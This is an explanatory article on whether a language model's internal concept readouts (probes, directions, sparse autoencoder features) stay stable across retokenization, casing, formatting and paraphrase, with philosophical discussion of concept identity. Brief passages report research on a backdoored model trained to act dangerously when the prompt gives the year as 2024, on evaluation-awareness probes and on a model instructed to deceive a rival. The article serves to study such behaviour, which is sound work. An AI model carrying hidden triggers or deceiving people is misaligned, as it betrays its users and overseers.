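# Testing whether a language model's internal concepts survive changes of tokenization, formatting and syntax

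## Tokens, activations and the ways researchers read concepts from them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside the network between the text and the prediction. Much of that study is a search for concepts. Researchers look for a part of the model's internal state that responds when, for example, a text names a landmark or makes a false claim, and they treat that part as the model's representation of the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can recognise in different contexts. The condition about contexts is demanding because the same claim can appear in capitals or lower case, in running prose or in a form with labelled fields,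 and with or without typing errors, and a component that represents the claim ought to respond to all of these versions. Testing whether it does requires knowing how text enters a model and how researchers read concepts from its internal state.

### From text to tokens

A capable model continues the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". A computer stores this prompt as 31 bytes, one for each letter and space. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts those bytes into chunks called tokens, drawn from a fixed list (the vocabulary), and gives the network each token's number on that list. Short common words usually take one token each, while rarer words are split into several. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) mention in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", which brings the prompt to about ten tokens.

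Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in two stages. To build the vocabulary, developers split a large body of text into bytes, then repeatedly merge the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token and add it to the vocabulary. To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. This procedure is deterministic, so a given text always yields the same sequence of tokens, called its canonical tokenization.

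Tokenizers sometimes split words differently than a person would guess. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", even though its vocabulary contains both "Th" and "ing" (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*). Small changes to a text can also change the split. *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?* (2022) gives the example of "signature", which is a single token with a space before it, "sign" and "ature" without the space, and "SIGN" and "ATURE" in capitals.

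In those last cases the bytes differ, but a fixed vocabulary also allows many divisions of the same bytes. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, give the example of "probable", which can be one token or the two tokens "prob" and "able" if the vocabulary contains all three. They call any valid division other than the canonical one a retokenization. Let $\tau$ be the function that encodes a string $s$ into its canonical tokens and $\kappa$ the function that decodes tokens back into a string. A token sequence $\delta$ is a retokenization of $s$ if $\kappa(\delta) = s$ but $\delta \neq \tau(s)$. Researchers can therefore identify a retokenization by decoding the sequence, encoding the result and checking whether it differs from the original sequence.

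The number of ways to divide a string into tokens grows quickly with its length. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) draws these divisions as paths. Each position in the string is a point, each token in the vocabulary that fits between two points is an arrow, and every route from start to end is a valid division. A string of $n$ bytes has $n-1$ places to cut, so there are at most $2^{n-1}$ routes, or 128 for "probable". The true number is lower because many of the pieces are missing from the vocabulary, but Vieira and colleagues still count hundreds for "Hello, world".

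Training normally shows a model only the canonical division, though some developers deliberately mix in random ones. As Vieira and colleagues point out, the other divisions then never appear in the training data, however much of it there is. The network also works with list numbers, which don't indicate how a token is spelled. In GPT-2, the word "the" is token 1169, but split into "t" and "he" it becomes 83 and 258, and split into "th" and "e" it becomes 400 and 68. Models still handle unfamiliar divisions better than one might expect, apparently because their early layers put the fragments back together.

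### From tokens to activations

Each token number selects a vector, a long list of numbers that the model learned in training. A stack of layers then revises the vector at every token position. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation, and nearly every method below reads or changes activations.

Barez and colleagues write a layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, as two additions. If $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the activations that enter layer $\ell$, then

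$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The formula leaves out some rescaling. Each layer adds a vector to the activation it receives, so the activation at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that processes each position separately.

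Attention is the part that connects positions. An attention head computes three shorter vectors from the activation at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update position $t$, the head compares the query at $t$ with the key at every position $i$ up to and including $t$, and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

$$a_{t,i} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

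where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. It then adds up the values $v_i$ in proportion to those weights and writes the result, after one more linear step, into the stream at $t$. Later positions get no weight at all. In a standard transformer this is the only operation that carries information from one position to another, the structural fact on which *Sightline* (2026) builds its theory; hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with another mechanism, have a second route.

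In the Colosseum prompt, the activation at the first of the word's four fragments can depend only on "The" and that fragment, so it would be the same if the word had continued differently. Of the four, only the last fragment's activation can draw on the whole word. The model predicts the next token from the activation at the final position, "of", so attention has to carry information about the landmark to that position. Finally, the unembedding turns the final layer's vector there into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and "Rome" gets the highest.

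A word therefore also has no fixed position in the token sequence. If "Colosseum" is split into nine letters instead of four fragments, every later token shifts by five positions. Researchers who compare activations must first decide which positions to compare. They often choose the last token of a prompt or the full stop at the end of a statement, where attention can gather information from earlier tokens.

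### Directions, probes and sparse autoencoders

The methods for reading concepts mostly rely on the linear representation hypothesis, under which a concept corresponds to a direction $v$ in activation space and the projection $v \cdot h$ measures how strongly the concept is present in an activation $h$. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list several counterexamples.

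The simplest way to find such a direction is to subtract two averages. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote true and false statements on templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]." They ran the statements through models of the LLaMA-2 family and saved the activation above the closing full stop at one middle layer. With $\mu^+$ for the mean over true statements and $\mu^-$ for the mean over false ones, the direction is

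$$v = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

A new statement gets the score $v \cdot h$. If true statements score high and false ones low, including statements on other topics, researchers take this as evidence that the model represents truth along $v$. Two directions with the same name can come from examples labelled in different ways. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), for instance, labels its examples by the answer the model gave, whether or not it was correct, because it studies the model's own judgement.

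A linear probe is a small classifier that learns its direction from labelled examples. It computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $g$ turns the result into probabilities, and training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce errors on the labels. The probe usually classifies the training examples at least as well as a difference of means, but other properties can distort its direction. Marks and Tegmark show that if another property overlaps with truth in the activation space, the probe's direction tilts away from truth to avoid the interference. In their experiments, the difference of means classified about as well and had more influence on the model's output. A successful probe shows that one can decode the property from the activation, but not that the model uses it, since a property can be present in the stream without any later layer drawing on it. A flexible enough probe can also fit nearly anything,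 so a standard check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much better it does on the real ones.

Both of these methods need someone to name the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on a large number of activations from one place in the model. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ from that list. A common training objective is to minimise

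$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term rewards a faithful copy and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero, so a few active units must represent each activation. Each unit is an SAE feature. To label it, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) give examples in *Position*. One feature responds to the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish passages, and is the kind researchers hope to find. Another responds to a spelling pattern, labeled "something that ends in 'it'".

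There are reasons to be cautious about the claim that SAE features are units into which the model's own representation divides. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train an SAE twice on the same data with different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match. They also describe absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a narrower feature has partly replaced it. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" if "short" has its own feature. Peng and colleagues note that on 113 tasks of recognising a concept that the researchers had named in advance, classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built directly on the activations. They conclude that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody had thought to look for.

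All three kinds of readout produce scores, which researchers often evaluate with the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. With three positives and two negatives, a readout that orders five of the six pairs correctly has an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a change of format that raises every score by the same amount does not change it, though it may make a detector with a fixed threshold much less accurate.

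### Removing and copying

To find out whether a model uses what a readout finds, researchers interfere with the computation. One way is removal. Given a direction $w$, they subtract the part of the activation that lies along it,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w,$$

and let the model carry on. They can also overwrite the whole output of an attention head with zeros, or with its average over many texts. If the model then gets worse at the task in question, the removed part probably contributed to it, although crude removal can damage other things as well. If nothing changes, the result is hard to read. The model may hold the same information elsewhere, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup heads that take over when another head fails, making up about 70% of the lost effect in one measurement.

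Activation patching replaces an activation with one copied from another run, instead of deleting it. In Lincroft and colleagues' running example, the software saves the model's activations on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. It then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of", but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the saved one from "Tower". The model's prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris", so in this setting that single activation was sufficient to carry the difference between the two landmarks. Copying from a prompt that lacks the behaviour into one that shows it tests whether the original activation was necessary. An activation can be sufficient without being necessary. If either of two heads can do a job alone, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking one has no effect because the other still does the job.

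A patch can only reveal parts of the model that deal with what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the Colosseum too. Copying from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that handle the landmark, and copying from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds the parts that handle the language of the prompt. If the prompts differ in two ways, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

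### What a readout may have learned

Readouts such as directions, probes and SAE feature labels each come from a particular collection of texts, and whoever wrote or gathered those texts also determined their length, layout and wording. A readout can pick up anything that correlates with the concept in that collection.

Sometimes a model's activations mainly reflect surface features of the text. Marks and Tegmark plotted activations from the smallest model they used for statements like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". The points grouped by features such as the presence of the token "eighty", and hardly by truth. In a larger model, activations taken at the last word sometimes grouped by that word, so all the statements ending in "China" sat together whether they were true or false. The full stop would have been a better place to take them.

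A high score does little to rule this out. Barez and colleagues describe a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) of a model trained to behave well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and dangerously when it gave 2024. A direction built only from a question about doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one version and "no" in the other, identified the dangerous cases with an AUROC above 0.99. That makes it useful as an alarm, but MacDiarmid and colleagues explained the result by noting that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them, which leaves open what this one represented. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) concludes that chance is the wrong baseline for judging a probe. Its best probe scored 0.97, but surface features of the prompts alone accounted for all but 0.17 of that. Surface features can also account for nearly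 everything a probe detects. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a probe for whether a model is being evaluated labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests as evaluations when they were laid out like a benchmark.

Suppose every example of a concept in the training texts is a multiple-choice question and every counterexample is a chat message. A readout for the concept and a readout for multiple-choice layout will give the same scores on these texts and on any others gathered the same way. Telling the two readouts apart requires texts that have either the concept or the multiple-choice layout, but not both.

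## What it would take to call it the same concept

One way to get such texts is to rewrite existing ones. A surface rewrite changes a text's presentation, such as its casing, layout or division into tokens, and is meant to preserve its meaning. If a readout for landmarks gives a sentence the same score before and after the rewrite, the model may represent landmarks independently of form, but that claim can mean several things, and some are much easier to establish than others.

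### Invariance and three further conditions

Let $h(x)$ be the activation that a model computes on a text $x$ at some chosen layer and position, $r$ a readout, and $G$ a family of surface rewrites. The readout is invariant over $G$ if

$$r(h(g(x))) \approx r(h(x)) \quad \text{for every } g \in G$$

and every text $x$ under study. The definition leaves two things open, how close the scores must be and which rewrites belong to $G$, and researchers have to fill in both. No readout is simply invariant. It may be invariant over changes of casing and fail on typing errors.

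A readout that returns 7 for every text is invariant over every family, but it is useless because it doesn't discriminate, meaning that its score doesn't change when the meaning changes. The size of the change in a good readout's score provides a scale for judging invariance, which the definition of invariance lacks. If turning a true statement into a false one moves the score by 2, a shift of 0.1 from capital letters hardly matters, but a shift of 1.5 does. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, apply the same idea to a readout of what a model believes. Placing A left of B describes the same arrangement as placing B right of A, so the activations for sentences that make these two claims should lie close together along the direction for truth, and the activation for a sentence that denies the arrangement should lie far from both.

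Whether a change tests invariance or discrimination depends on the concept. Adding "not" to "The Colosseum is in Rome" should change a readout for truth but not a readout for landmarks. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates the study of a system's concepts from the study of its propositions for this sort of reason. The concepts *kill* and *humans* can both be active whether the system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Evidence that two concepts survive a change of word order therefore doesn't show that the proposition survived.

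The test should also include rewrites that were not used to fit the probe, because a probe trained on both capitals and lower case may have learned the two cases separately. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a probe for truth whose accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences, even after some training on other negations.

Finally, the model has to use what the readout finds. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides a network into an upstream system that produces the activation and a downstream system that turns it into an output. The downstream system must use the information in the activation to do its task. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a test in which a prompt describes someone going out in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the activation for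 "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that activation as a belief. To support the claim that the concept is the same across formats, the push would have to work equally well when the prompt is in capitals or laid out as a form.

Use is harder to check for beliefs than for grammar. If researchers edit the activation for "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are", and there is little else to expect. A belief has no single expected effect. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, and these models would behave quite differently.

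### Three strengths of claim

"The model represents landmarks in every format" could mean that the information can be recovered from each format with some readout, possibly a different one for each. It could mean that the same readout works in every format. Or it could mean that the cause is shared, so that changing one component of the model changes its behaviour in the same way in every format.

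Researchers use two tests to separate recoverable information from a shared readout. In a transfer test, they fit a readout on one presentation and score it on another. In a refit test, they fit a new readout on the rewritten text and score it on more text of the same kind. Success in the refit test shows that the information is still there, even if the old readout fails. Both tests only read activations, so showing a shared cause also requires removing and copying them.

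Even if the same readout works in two formats, the model's answers may not have the same cause in both. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, find that the attention heads with the most format-independent outputs are largely different from the heads that drive the model's answers. Conversely, one head could in principle drive the answers in two formats while writing a different vector in each.

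*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, and sorts the existing notions into a similar-looking set of levels. At the most permissive level, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At the next, the information must also bear on the system's goals or be in a format that later stages could use. At the most demanding, the system must actually use the information. None of these levels requires comparing states across formats, so a model could meet all of them separately in each one. For example, it might have one state that meets them for the landmark in running prose and an unrelated state that meets them in forms.

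The review does help with a weakness of refit tests. Baker and colleagues note that the retina's output already contains the identity of the object a person is looking at, but in a format that needs much more processing to read out. Similarly, the raw bytes of a prompt contain everything it says, so a sufficiently powerful readout could recover any concept from them without the model. Showing that a concept is recoverable is therefore informative only if researchers restrict the readout to a simple kind, usually a linear one.

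### A toy model with two axes

A tiny example shows how information can be recoverable in every format without a shared readout. Let $c$ be 1 if a text mentions a landmark and $-1$ if it does not, and suppose that activations have only two numbers. In format A, ordinary prose, the model stores the concept on axis 1. In format B, a form with labelled fields, it stores the concept on axis 2:

$$h_A = (c, 0), \qquad h_B = (0, c).$$

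A difference of means fitted on format A gives the direction $(2, 0)$. This direction gives every format B activation a score of zero, whether or not the text mentions a landmark, so the AUROC is 0.5. A new readout fitted on format B uses axis 2 and separates the texts perfectly. The transfer test therefore performs at chance while the refit test succeeds, and both results are correct.

Researchers who fit one readout on both formats together get the direction $(1, 1)$, which scores every text as $c$ and so works perfectly in both. This looks like a shared readout, but its flaw becomes clear if we add a third axis and a format C that stores the concept there.

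| Readout | AUROC in A | AUROC in B | AUROC in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fitted on B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Fitted on A and B together | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Fitted afresh on each format | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The combined readout is the sum of two separate readouts. Real activations have thousands of axes, so a probe can sum many more than two. A probe trained on twenty templates can therefore pass on all twenty even if the model has no common code for the concept. Only a test on a format that the researchers held out of the probe's training would reveal this, which is the main reason for the coverage condition.

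Adding readouts works here because the unused axis carries no signal. Suppose it instead carries another property $d$, also 1 or $-1$, that is unrelated to $c$ and three times as strong, so that $h_A = (c, 3d)$ and $h_B = (3d, c)$. A linear readout with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ separates format A perfectly only if $|w_1| > 3|w_2|$, and format B only if $|w_2| > 3|w_1|$. No pair of weights meets both conditions, although a readout fitted on either format alone is perfect. A nonlinear readout could recover $c$ from both formats by checking which number has size 3 and reading the other one. But that readout detects the format and switches between axes accordingly, and most people would hesitate to call it evidence of a single representation. A claim about a shared readout, like a claim about recoverable information, therefore depends on the kinds of readout allowed.

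Herrmann and Levinstein draw almost the same diagram, with topics in place of formats. In their version, the direction for truth among sentences about cities is nearly at right angles to the direction for truth among sentences about plants. They call the missing property uniformity, which requires the same decoding method in every domain. Even if the model keeps truth on one axis, they count reversing the sign in some domains as a different method. In a transfer test, a reversed sign would give an AUROC near 0 instead of 0.5.

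Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, found both kinds of disagreement between refitted and frozen probes in real models. In one experiment, the prompt gave Llama-3.1-8B a secret bit, 0 or 1, and instructed it to tell an ally the truth and to deceive a rival. Jayabahu fitted probes for the bit on conversations with allies and scored them on conversations with rivals, using fourteen variants of the instruction. A single probe, fitted on a reference wording and then frozen, had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 across the variants. Probes refitted for each variant ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which on their own might suggest that some wordings made the model lose or invert the truth. On the variant with the largest gap, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both had been perfect on new conversations with allies.

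The disagreement comes from the fitting texts, as in the earlier example of multiple-choice questions and chat messages. With an ally, the true bit is always the answer the model should give, and with a rival it is always the opposite. Refitting can therefore mislead, but freezing isn't always safer. In an experiment with Gemma-2-9B, Jayabahu took a direction from a task where the prompt stated the bit and applied it to one where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. The frozen direction fell to 0.282, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000. As in the toy model, the information was present but could not be read reliably with the old direction.

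### Why a model should not ignore form

A language model's activations have to retain some information about form, so they should not be completely unchanged by a rewrite. The model needs that information to spell words, reproduce a quotation with its errors, and continue a table in the layout of the rows above. If "The Colosseum is in the city of" and the same prompt in capitals produced identical activations at the final position, the model would have to give "Rome" the same probability after both prompts, and likewise "ROME".

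Trained models fall between the two extremes that Jain and colleagues describe for retokenization. Without any invariance, an unfamiliar division into tokens would corrupt the prompt. A model with exact invariance would do the same computation for every division, so nobody could tell from its behaviour which one it had received.

The requirement should therefore apply to the readout, which is the concept's score along a direction $v$. If a rewrite adds a vector $s$ to the activation, the score changes by $v \cdot s$. This is zero whenever $s$ is at right angles to $v$, however long $s$ is, but even a small $s$ can distort the score badly if it points along $v$.

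Sometimes a rewrite $g$ changes the activation in a predictable way, called equivariance, in which a fixed operation $T_g$ satisfies $h(g(x)) = T_g\,h(x)$ for every text $x$. In the two-axis model, going from format A to format B swaps the axes. If all the model's concepts moved by this same swap, anyone who knew the format could undo the swap and keep using the old readout.

Whether to call this one representation or two depends partly on purpose. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, meant to make a representation useful to the people who study it. They mention that probes for the truth of compound sentences work better at later layers, and argue that a method that predicted where to look for each sentence could restore uniformity. By that standard, the two-axis model might pass once someone had worked out the swap. The standard is reasonable for judging a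 measuring instrument, but a model that hasn't changed can come to meet it because researchers have improved their methods.

### Small changes add up

Two texts can have the same meaning, and the second can have the same meaning as a third, and then the first and third have the same meaning too. Closeness between activations doesn't work like this. Let $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_n$ be a chain of texts in which each is a rewrite of the one before, and suppose that no single rewrite moves the activation by more than $e$. The triangle inequality gives

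$$\|h(x_n) - h(x_0)\| \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|h(x_i) - h(x_{i-1})\| \le n e,$$

and the total reaches $ne$ if every step points the same way. Say that true and false statements lie 2 apart along a direction, with the threshold halfway, and that $e$ is 0.1. Eleven rewrites, each of them negligible, could carry a true statement over to the false side. Steps in unrelated directions do less damage, since the distance then grows roughly with $\sqrt{n}$. But rewrites of one kind, such as one typing error after another, may well push in a consistent direction.

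Researchers should therefore compare each version with the original, not just with its neighbour in the chain. They should also say whether $G$ includes combinations of rewrites. This is easy for retokenization, because any division of a text into tokens is one step from any other, so a bound over the whole family covers every chain. But for typing errors, a family that includes every sequence of single-letter changes also includes changes of meaning, since four such changes turn "cold" into "cord", "card", "ward" and finally "warm". Any claim about typing errors therefore needs a limit on their number.

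### Do the philosophical standards settle which rewrites count?

All of this depends on knowing which rewrites keep the concept the same. Philosophers have argued for well over a century about what makes two concepts the same, and some have recently proposed standards for language models, so their work is a reasonable place to look for a list of such rewrites.

Harding proposes three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, without insisting that they are necessary and sufficient. They apply to a particular task, defined as a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. The two-axis model can meet them on a task that contains only format A or only format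 B. If the task contains both, the whole pattern of activations can still carry the information and play a part in the output. The criteria do not involve comparing the axes, so they cannot establish whether the model has one representation of landmarks or two. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts that tying representation to a task suits Harding's practical aims, but argues that a general account should avoid doing so.

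The criterion of misrepresentation is more useful for rewrites. Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher explains this by saying that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. The explanation works only if the model's internal state can misrepresent the word and the output goes wrong with it. Suppose someone misspells "Colosseum" so badly that the model no longer answers "Rome". If a readout tracks the model's own representation of the landmark, its score should fall too. A score that stayed high would be invariant but would no longer describe that representation. A test should require invariance only where the model still interprets the rewritten text correctly, so it should record the model's answers alongside the scores.

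Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement includes the rule that rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the belief that researchers extract. The rule doesn't determine which rewrites keep the meaning, and the distinction is easy to blur. In one of their own examples, they pair "Seven is larger than two" with "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", and say that it would be hard to make sense of a model that firmly believed one and doubted the other. That is true, but the second sentence is a weaker claim that follows from the first, so the two don't mean the same thing. Herrmann and Levinstein also warn that coherence cannot identify a belief on its own, because properties such as "most Westerners believe this sentence" can satisfy it about as well as truth, so a readout that passes every test of invariance may still track something other than the intended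 concept.

The philosophy of language offers a more definite test. Gottlob Frege distinguished what an expression refers to from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" refer to the same man, but learning that Orwell was Blair can be informative, while being told that Orwell was Orwell never is. Christopher Peacocke built on this idea in a criterion quoted by Margolis and Laurence (2023) in *Concepts*, their entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under his criterion, two concepts are distinct if exchanging one for the other can turn an uninformative thought into a potentially informative one.

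The criterion is easy to apply to some rewrites. Nobody learns anything from "The Colosseum is the COLOSSEUM", so changing the case keeps the concept. Someone might learn something from "The Colosseum is the Flavian Amphitheatre", so swapping in the other name changes the concept, even though both names refer to the same building.

Translation is harder, as a puzzle by Saul Kripke shows. Pierre grows up in France and believes what he would express as "Londres est jolie". He later moves to London, learns English without discovering that this city is Londres, and sincerely says "London is not pretty". Pierre would learn something from "Londres is London", which a fluent bilingual would find trivial. If Peacocke's criterion depends on what a particular thinker finds informative, whether a change of language or script keeps the concept depends on the model and not only on which words a dictionary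 treats as equivalent. Jerry Fodor raised a deeper objection, which Margolis and Laurence also report. Someone can think of the number two as the only even prime or as the sum of one and one, and it isn't clear why they couldn't also think of a sense in more than one way. If they can, we would need a separate test for whether two senses are the same.

Philosophers also disagree about what a concept is, and their answers give different verdicts on the two-axis model:

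- If a concept is an ability, for instance to tell landmarks from other things and draw conclusions about them, a model that does this equally well in both formats has one concept.
- If a concept is a word in an internal language of thought, the verdict depends on how one counts words. Rescorla (2023), in *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, explains that Fodor distinguished mental words by their formal syntax, roughly their shape. If the axis is the shape, the model has two words for the same thing.
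- If a concept is a sense, a difference of axis may not matter. Peacocke allows one concept to have different mental representations in different people, and it seems a small step to allow this within one model.
- Rey (1998), in *Concepts*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a view on which people share concepts because of their physical and social surroundings, and not because of anything inside them. On that view no comparison of activations could settle the matter. Two-factor theories add an internal component that helps to explain behaviour, and interpretability could at most test that component.

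The facts about the two-axis model are not in dispute, since two equations fully specify it. Margolis and Laurence argue that the disagreement over concepts is still not just about words, because each view of concepts is part of a larger disagreement about how to explain the mind. An experimenter, though, only needs to report whether the information is recoverable, whether the readout is shared, whether the cause is shared, and which rewrites each result covers. Also calling the concept "the same" would add no information about what the model will do.

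Researchers have to draw up a list of rewrites for each concept, because the philosophical standards don't provide one. A single list won't work for every concept. Capitals, for example, are harmless for a readout of landmarks but may be part of the meaning for a readout of anger, since people type in capitals to shout. Retokenization is the easiest case to defend because the two versions are the same string of bytes. Nothing in the text differs that could change its meaning, so any change in a readout must come from how the model processes the tokens.

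## Choosing a rewrite and checking that it keeps the meaning

Every other rewrite changes the text itself, so researchers have to show that it keeps the meaning. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) offers software with a catalogue of 68 rewrites, ranging from doubled spaces to paraphrases. The table lists the main kinds, starting with those that change the least.

| Rewrite | What changes | What stays | Main confound |
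|---|---|---|---|
| Retokenization | Token boundaries | Every byte | More tokens, in unfamiliar combinations |
| Whitespace and names in code | Spacing, spelling of names | What the program does | Forms that programmers rarely write |
| Casing, punctuation, typing errors | A few characters | Nearly all spelling | Accidental new words, different token splits |
| Script | Every letter | The words and their order | Less training text in one script |
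| Delimiters, markup, templates | Text around the content | The content | Shifted positions, hints about the kind of task |
| Word order | Order and emphasis | Most of the words | Rare constructions, changed roles |
| Paraphrase | Words and grammar | The claim | Shifts of meaning, different length |
| Translation | The language | The claim, roughly | The model's skill in that language |
| Question type | What the model must produce | The fact in question | A different task |

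The order is approximate. A template comes below a typing error in the table, even though it leaves the original sentence intact, because the words it adds can change how a reader interprets the sentence.

Beginning at the top makes sense because failures are harder to interpret further down. If a readout fails after translation into French, the cause could be a change in meaning, the model's weak French or a different number of tokens.

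### What else a rewrite changes

Retokenization usually makes a prompt longer. Jain and colleagues give each canonical token a chosen probability of being randomly split into shorter tokens. Each split adds tokens and moves every later token to a higher position. If a score changes, that shift could be the cause rather than the unfamiliar fragments. One remedy is to move a boundary instead of adding one, for example by replacing GPT-2's "T" and "hing" with "Th" and "ing". Jain and colleagues' procedure can't do this because it keeps all the old boundaries.

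Typing errors can also leave the number of tokens unchanged. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured the effect of a typo at the misspelled word itself, using only neighbouring-key errors that kept the word's token count the same. Researchers who cannot match token counts can check whether the difference matters. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared Serbian sentences in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. The two versions differed by only one or two tokens on average, and the size of the difference had almost no correlation (0.055) with how many SAE features they shared.

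Edits at the end of a text need extra care because many readouts use the activation at the last token or the closing full stop. Deleting the full stop moves the measurement to a different token.

A paraphrase's length can affect the result even when researchers read every token position. Suppose they count an SAE feature as present if it is active anywhere in the text, and it is active by accident on 1% of tokens, independently. The chance of a false positive is then 18% for a 20-token text and 33% for a 40-token paraphrase.

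Unfamiliarity is the hardest confound to remove. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) uses 24 rules to rewrite Java and Python code. Eighteen insert spaces and six change the casing style of names, for example from `sortedLst` to `sorted_lst`. The rules should not affect what a program does, but some of them produce code that hardly anyone writes. On GitHub, Li and colleagues found 144 million occurrences of "()" in Java code and only 195,000 with a space between the brackets. If a readout fails on the spaced form, the reason may be that the model has seen little code like it.

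A common measure of unfamiliarity is perplexity. For a text with tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})\right),$$

so a model that gave every token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, use it to put typing errors, translations and inverted "Yoda" word order on a single scale. They checked the measure on OLMo, a family of models with public training data, and found that perplexity closely tracked how rare a statement's word sequences were in that data.

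Perplexity is misleading for retokenization because it averages over tokens. Suppose a model gives "probable" a probability of 1/1000 as one token. If the word is split in two, "prob" gets 1/2000 and "able", which is then easy to predict, gets 1/2. The split version is four times less likely, but its perplexity is about 63 instead of 1000, so it looks more familiar. Averaging over bytes instead of tokens fixes this, giving a perplexity of 2.4 for the single token and 2.8 for the pair.

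Researchers can apply the same rewrite to texts with and without the concept, although this doesn't make the rewritten texts less strange to the model. If the strangeness only raises or lowers all the scores by the same amount, the readout will still separate the two groups.

It also helps to apply one rewrite at a time. Tran's software is built to do this and leaves any chaining to the user. The order of chained rewrites matters, because capitalising each word of "hello world" and then joining the words gives "HelloWorld", while the reverse order gives a different string. The rewrite should also stay within the part of the prompt under study. Jain and colleagues keep the wrapper in its canonical tokens, and on their coding tasks they put typos only in the plain-language description of the function.

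### Small edits that change the meaning

Changing only the capitalization of a text can change its meaning. "Polish furniture" is a kind of furniture, while "polish furniture" is an instruction. "The treaty protects US" and "The treaty protects us" also make different claims. Putting everything in capitals doesn't avoid the problem, since "POLISH FURNITURE" could mean either, and the capitals may also read as shouting.

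Quotation marks can make a word refer to itself, as in '"Rome" has four letters'. They can also signal doubt, as in 'The "expert" arrived late'. Quotation marks around a whole sentence attribute it to someone, and a template such as "Assess this claim:" has a similar effect. In both cases the sentence is unchanged, but the prompt no longer asserts it. This could matter a lot for a readout of what the text asserts, though it hardly matters for a readout of landmarks.

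A rewrite that only adds or removes markup, such as bold type, can change what a sentence suggests. For example, "Anna didn't steal the **money**" suggests that she stole something else, while "**Anna** didn't steal the money" suggests that someone else took it.

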